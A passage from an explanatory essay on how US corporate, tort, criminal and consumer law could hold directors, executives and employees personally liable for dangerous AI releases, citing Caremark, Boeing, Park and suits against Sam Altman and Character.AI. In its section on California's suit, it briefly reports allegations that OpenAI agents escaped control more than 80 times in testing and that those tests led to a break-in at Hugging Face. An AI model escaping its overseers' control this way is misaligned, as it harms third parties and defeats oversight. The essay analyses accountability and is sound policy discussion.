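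Letting the chief executive overrule the officer weakens the veto, and some companies may prefer to leave that power to the board. But it avoids deadlock, and the chief executive would rarely use the power because she would have to put her own name to the decision. The directors would also learn of the disagreement before the release, whereas NASA's decision-makers never heard that Allan McDonald had refused to sign.

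The officer also needs protection from being dismissed for refusing a release. If she blocks a dangerous model, no disaster follows, and her colleagues may remember only the lost sales. If the chief executive could dismiss her for that, she or her replacement would soon approve everything.

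## When courts reach directors, executives and employees

A company can decide who is accountable internally for a release, but it can't decide whom injured people, shareholders or prosecutors take to court. In the United States, all three can pursue a person whom no company policy names as responsible, though that person seldom has to pay damages or face criminal punishment. Shareholders who sue directors usually have to prove something close to deliberate neglect, insurers pay most settlements, and few criminal laws cover the approval of a dangerous product. The suits against Sam Altman rely on a more promising claim, that an executive is liable for harm he personally helped to cause.

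### Directors who never asked

Directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the public. If a disastrous release costs the company money, shareholders can bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf against the people who harmed it. Any damages go to the company, so the families of the hospital patients would get nothing from the suit.

Delaware's duty of oversight takes its name from Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over charges that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. In 1996 the judge William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. He thought a claim that they had failed in this duty was possibly the hardest in company law to win. Under the test that Delaware's Supreme Court later adopted, directors are liable if they utterly failed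 to set up such a system, or if they had one and consciously ignored it. Either way, the plaintiff must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to oversee a company's risks. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had seen worrying test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject, and didn't require managers to report such results. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

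In 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, applied this reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Zurn ruled that these allegations, if true, satisfied both parts of the test. The directors then settled for $237.5 million without admitting fault. Their insurers paid the whole sum, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety.

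The invented company's directors had handed release decisions to the chief executive two years earlier. If they had never asked for regular reports on the safety of its models, their position would be much like that of Blue Bell's board. They might still win, because Delaware judges have been reluctant to extend the duty of oversight from breaches of the law to ordinary business risks. In 2022 a judge dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to get into its customers' networks. The full board hadn't discussed cybersecurity for 26 months, but it had assigned the subject to two committees. The judge thought the committees' reporting was poor but saw no bad faith. The shareholders also could point to no law that the company had broken. A board whose model had helped a gang attack hospitals would likewise argue that its company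 had broken no law.

California's SB 53 could weaken that defence, because it requires large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Directors who knew that staff were skipping a promised test would be ignoring a breach of the law, not just taking a business risk.

Shareholders can sue more easily when a whole board ignored safety than when one director did. Normally the board decides whether the company sues anyone, and shareholders can bypass it only if at least half the directors couldn't judge the matter impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. The plaintiff must still prove each director's bad faith, so a director who had asked for safety reports in writing would have a good defence.

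Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are harder for private plaintiffs to sue. The committee belongs to a nonprofit with no shareholders, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California are mainly responsible for enforcing the duties of the nonprofit's directors.

#### Carelessness, experts and charter clauses

Carelessness would be easier to prove than bad faith, but most large Delaware companies have ruled out damages for carelessness. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, had been grossly negligent when they approved its sale after a two-hour meeting. The court had asked whether any director deserved separate treatment, but the directors all defended the decision together, so it judged them as a group. The case alarmed directors and their insurers, and a year later Delaware allowed companies to add a charter clause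 that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness.

Such a clause doesn't cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing breaches of the law. It also binds only the company and its shareholders, so it doesn't limit claims by injured outsiders. Since 2022 companies have been able to protect senior officers in the same way, but not against claims that belong to the company, including derivative suits.

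Directors may also rely in good faith on officers, committees and outside experts if the company chose them with reasonable care and the subject is within their competence. A director who approved a release after reading a favourable report from the Safety Advisory Group would normally have this defence. It would be weaker if she knew that the testers had a third of their usual time. The statute protects directors and members of board committees, so the chief executive can't use it to defend what she did as an officer.

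### Officers and the people they injure

In January 2023 a Delaware judge, Travis Laster, confirmed that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upwards, but are liable only if they act in bad faith. The duty is broadest for a chief executive, whose area is the whole company. In the invented company, it would apply most directly to the chair of the release committee, if he was an officer, because he read page 19 and told nobody.

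But the McDonald's case also shows how hard it is to pursue one officer. Laster dismissed the claims against the directors that March. Because the board was impartial, it had the right to decide whether the company would sue Fairhurst, so the shareholders' suit against him ended as well.

Injured people don't face that obstacle. Under ordinary American tort law, which compensates people for wrongs done to them, an officer or employee who personally commits a wrong is liable to the victim even if she was doing her job. The plaintiff must show that the person took part in the wrongful act, directed it or knowingly approved it, since a title alone doesn't make someone liable.

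California's Supreme Court applied this to a group decision in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a burglary, a woman in a Los Angeles housing complex put up extra outdoor lights. The board of the owners' association ordered her to disconnect them, and that night an intruder attacked her in her home. The court allowed her to sue the directors personally for negligence. She had to show that they had authorised or taken part in the conduct, or had failed to deal with a danger they knew or should have known about. She also had to show that a sensible person with their knowledge would have acted differently.

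This legal test suits a release committee well, although the directors of a housing complex and the executives of an AI company are very different defendants. All four members who voted yes took part in the decision. The chair knew about the missing test, so he would find it hardest to argue that a sensible person would have voted as he did. The others would have to explain why they read only a summary.

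They could also argue that the motion would have passed without them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, rejects a similar excuse. In its example, three people lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff, and each is a cause even though any two of them would have been enough. This reasoning matches the test that Braham and van Hees use for votes. Not every court follows the Restatement.

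The families would find it harder to connect the release to the deaths, because a gang chose to attack the hospitals. A court would ask whether the committee should have foreseen that, and page 19 would help show that it should have.

### Who pays in the end

A company can promise to pay its directors' and officers' legal bills and some of what they owe, an arrangement called indemnity. It can also buy them insurance. The table shows what a Delaware company may pay and what a typical policy covers.

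| Who brings the case | What the company may pay | What the insurer usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Legal costs, but not a settlement or damages | Legal costs, settlements and damages |
| Injured outsiders | Legal costs, settlements and damages, if the person acted in good faith | Often nothing for deaths and injuries, which the company's other policies may cover |
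| Prosecutors | Legal costs and fines, if the person also had no reason to think the conduct was unlawful | Legal costs, until a final finding of guilt |

The company can't pay directors' damages in a derivative suit because it would be paying itself. Insurance pays instead, which is why Boeing's directors paid nothing. The legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money.

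Insurers typically refuse to cover fraud or deliberate crime once a court has made a final finding, and California forbids them to cover losses the insured person caused wilfully. An executive accused of wilful misconduct therefore has a strong reason to settle before a judge or jury decides. A settlement gets victims money sooner, but the public may never find out who decided to release the model.

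Policies also have limits, which an AI disaster could easily exceed. In the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a November 2026 suit against five AI developers, Public Citizen and three other groups cite a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Indemnity from the company is also inadequate protection if the company goes bankrupt.

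California law protects ordinary employees of OpenAI and Anthropic by requiring employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs or following instructions, unless they believed the instructions were unlawful. The head of the hacking team would probably qualify if she worked in California.

### Crimes that need no guilty mind

Prosecutors normally have to prove that a defendant knew what he was doing, which is difficult when knowledge is scattered across a company. The responsible corporate officer doctrine removes that difficulty for a few offences. Its leading case, *United States v. Park* (1975), concerned John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in the chain's Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction,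 for which he had been fined $250, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so.

This doctrine deals with the problem of many hands more directly than any other in American law. The prosecutor needs to show only that the president had the power to fix the violation, without tracing a decision through committees or proving what the president knew. The president can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Penalties can be heavier than Park's. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg company executives, Jack and Peter DeCoster, after contaminated eggs had made thousands of people ill. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew of the contamination.

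However, the doctrine in this strict form applies mainly to food, medicines and medical devices. Some environmental laws also mention responsible corporate officers, but usually require proof of negligence or knowledge. No federal law makes it a crime to release an unsafe AI model, so an AI company's chief executive can't be convicted under the doctrine for failing to prevent such a release. If Congress made it a crime on the same terms as food law, the chief executive who gave the hacking team ten days could be guilty without having heard of page 19.

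### The pilot Boeing's prosecutors charged

Prosecutors charged only one person over the 737 MAX, its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. Forkner dealt with the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. In 2016 he discovered in a simulator that MCAS worked at lower speeds than he had told them, and he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors alleged that he then kept this from the officials so that airlines could avoid costly simulator training.

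Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. A judge threw out two of the six charges, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted him of the other four after less than two hours of deliberation.

Forkner had not designed MCAS and had no power to ground the aircraft after the first crash. The people who made those decisions faced no charges. When Boeing settled its own criminal case in 2021 for $2.5 billion, including compensation, the Justice Department stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. The statement covered the deception of the officials, which was the offence charged, but not every decision that made the aircraft dangerous.

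That distinction largely explains why prosecutors charged a pilot. Fraud requires a lie or deliberate concealment, so prosecutors tend to charge whoever communicated with the regulator. A committee can approve a dangerous design without any member lying. At an AI company, the person most exposed to a fraud charge might be the employee who writes the safety report or briefs officials, rather than the executive who set the testing schedule but said nothing false.

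Executives can face legal claims over what they tell investors. In September 2022 Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million to settle a claim by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that he had misled investors after the crashes about the aircraft's safety. He did not admit or deny the claim. The SEC normally requires people who settle to promise not to accept reimbursement for the penalty from a company or insurer, so the settlement probably cost him more than the $237.5 million settlement cost Boeing's directors.

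### Raine and the other suits against Sam Altman

Several families have sued Altman personally, along with OpenAI, over deaths that they blame on ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that Altman knowingly brought forward the model's May 2024 launch while bypassing safety procedures. They cite reports that OpenAI's preparedness team later described the testing as "squeezed".

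The Raines also sue ten unidentified employees, who they say took part in the shortened testing, authorised it or overrode advice to delay. They plan to add the names when they learn them. Their description includes engineers as well as executives and, read literally, covers anyone who "participated in" the shortened testing. It could include a tester who objected to the schedule but did the work, as well as the person who set it. The tester would need a lawyer while a court decided whether she had done anything wrong.

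OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its filing said that Raine had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). If a jury agrees that ChatGPT did not cause the death, the claims against Altman fail too, and nobody needs to decide what part he played in the launch.

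In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with others against OpenAI and Altman. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the total at 13. The judge's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Altman among the defendants. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge paused the cases until a trial judge took over. Grouping the cases lets lawyers share documents and testimony, so evidence about who approved GPT-4o would have to be produced only once.

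The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, makes the most specific allegation. It alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and that months of testing shrank to a week. If the plaintiffs can prove this, it is much better evidence of personal participation than his job title. OpenAI's safety framework could also help them, since it gives the release decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. To rebut the inference that he made the decision, Altman would have to identify the designate or show that someone else decided despite the framework.

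The family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, is also suing OpenAI and Altman in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him. OpenAI and Altman asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the suit because the mother's estate was already suing them in a California state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Seeborg refused in April 2026 because he considered the two claims different enough for both to continue. Altman, certain employees and some investors must therefore defend the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026), but Seeborg didn't decide whether any of them was to blame.

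A judge can also dismiss the claims against individuals and let the claim against their company continue. A federal judge did this in a trademark dispute over OpenAI's name, dismissing the claims against Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, as Courthouse News' *Trademark infringement case against OpenAI can proceed* (2025) reported. Trademark law is very different from wrongful death law, but the families could face the same result if they can't show what Altman himself did.

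### Florida's attempt to make Altman pay

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe while concealing its dangers. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) describes naming him in the suit as an unusual step.

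The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production. It also alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before a Google release, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test it. Florida makes the allegations about Altman's conduct "upon information and belief", meaning it does not claim first-hand knowledge. As support, it quotes an employee who said "We basically failed at the process." The quote suggests the testing went badly, but it describes a shared failure and doesn't show who ordered the launch.

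Florida's consumer law may not require the state to prove that Altman gave the order. A Florida appeals court held in 2008 that an individual can be liable under the law for taking part in deceptive practices or having the authority to control them. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes conduct the defendant should have known was unfair or deceptive. A chief executive would therefore gain little by blaming a committee or pleading ignorance. If a product has millions of users in the state, the penalties could total far more than Altman could expect to pay in a single family's suit.

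The state also wants restitution and court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). So far the two sides have fought mainly over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September the court sent it back to state court without deciding whether Altman did what Florida alleges. It ruled that the state's claims did not belong in federal court even though some relied on a breach of federal law, according to Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

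### California's unnamed defendants

California's suit, filed in November 2026, concerns the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, not the release of a model. Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", but has not named any individual. California courts let plaintiffs sue unidentified people this way and add their names later.

The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It blames "an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Blaming a culture is a sensible way to argue that the company should change, but if the state wants to hold individuals liable, it will have to find out who kept the tests running.

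The attorney general's office may struggle to hold individuals liable. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A California appeals court also said in 2002 that an individual's liability for unfair practices depends on personal participation in them and "unbridled control" over them. That is hard to prove when one group tests the models, another monitors them and a third responds to alerts.

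OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better controls on its agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Those promises would help OpenAI argue that a court order is unnecessary, but they don't rebut the allegation that it should have had such controls before July.

The suit by Public Citizen and its allies names no executives either, though it quotes several of them on the dangers of AI. The plaintiffs want a court to restrain the companies, and an order against a company also binds the people who act for it. If a judge ordered OpenAI to stop a test and Altman knowingly ignored the order, he could be in contempt of court even though the suit doesn't name him.

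### The founders of Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas faced similar claims over Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued them, their company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that the two men developed the underlying technology at Google, left when Google considered it too dangerous to release, and founded a company to release it anyway. Her allegation describes a personal decision more clearly than most allegations against executives of large companies, because two founders share responsibility with few colleagues.

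The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. If they had won on that point, the case against them there would have ended without any finding about their conduct. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury heard evidence about what the founders had known. The terms were undisclosed, so the public doesn't know whether either founder paid anything.

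### Who would be liable under the bills in Congress

None of the main federal proposals for regulating frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A company like Hugging Face would then no longer need to work out which OpenAI employee had been careless. But the developer is normally the company, so the executive who approved the model would be liable only under some other rule.

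Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, like the SAFE AI Act, would let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model's release. Executives could then excuse a release by saying the government had agreed to it. Congress could prevent this by stating that approval is no defence for anyone who withheld evidence to get it.

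Two narrower bills from 2025 address liability more directly. As introduced, the AI LEAD Act would let injured people sue developers over defective AI products in federal court. The GUARD Act would impose fines of up to $100,000 on anyone who makes a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it may encourage minors to harm themselves. That could include an executive, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the executive knew of the risk or recklessly ignored it.

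### Whether personal liability would make releases safer

The case for personal liability is that fines on a company fall mostly on its shareholders, while the people who approved the release keep their pay. An executive who could lose her own money would have a reason to ask about missing tests, and her lawyers would want her to.

The size of the possible harm weakens this incentive. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, saving society $100 million on average. A chief executive worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so the tests would save her only $500,000 on average, even if a court were certain to hold her liable and no insurer would help. If the delay would cost her a $1 million bonus, she is better off launching. If insurance covered her full liability, the tests would save her nothing.

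Making her liable for a larger sum can't fix this, because she has no more money to lose. Jail or a ban from running an AI company could deter her more, since nobody can insure against either. But both require stronger proof, unless courts apply a doctrine like the one in Park's case, which removes that requirement. Food law can use that doctrine because everyone agrees that a warehouse shouldn't have rats. People don't agree on how much testing a new AI model needs, so a chief executive could go to jail for falling short of a standard that didn't exist when she made the decision.

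The usual argument against liability is that it makes directors too cautious, and Delaware's exemption for carelessness rests partly on this idea. Shareholders who own many companies can absorb the failure of one, so they want directors to take worthwhile risks. But the hospital patients didn't buy shares and had no chance to spread their risk. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, directors who care only about shareholders will take too many risks, so the law should encourage some extra caution. Critics quoted by Tech Times worry that broad consumer-protection suits could discourage new products, which would be a loss if the products are useful and reasonably safe.

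Personal liability gives people another reason to hide mistakes and keep doubts out of writing. An executive who fears prosecution can also refuse to answer questions. If testers become defendants, as the wording of the Raines' complaint would allow, some may avoid safety work. Lawmakers could limit these effects by confining personal liability to people with the authority to approve, delay or stop a release, and by exempting employees who reported what they knew.

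Plaintiffs who sue a company can demand its documents and make executives testify as witnesses without suing them personally. Mira Murati testified this way in Musk's case. Suing an executive puts her own money at risk, though indemnity and insurance may remove most of that risk. It could also lead to a public finding about what she did, but only if the case reaches a verdict, and the Character.AI and Boeing directors' cases both ended in settlements.
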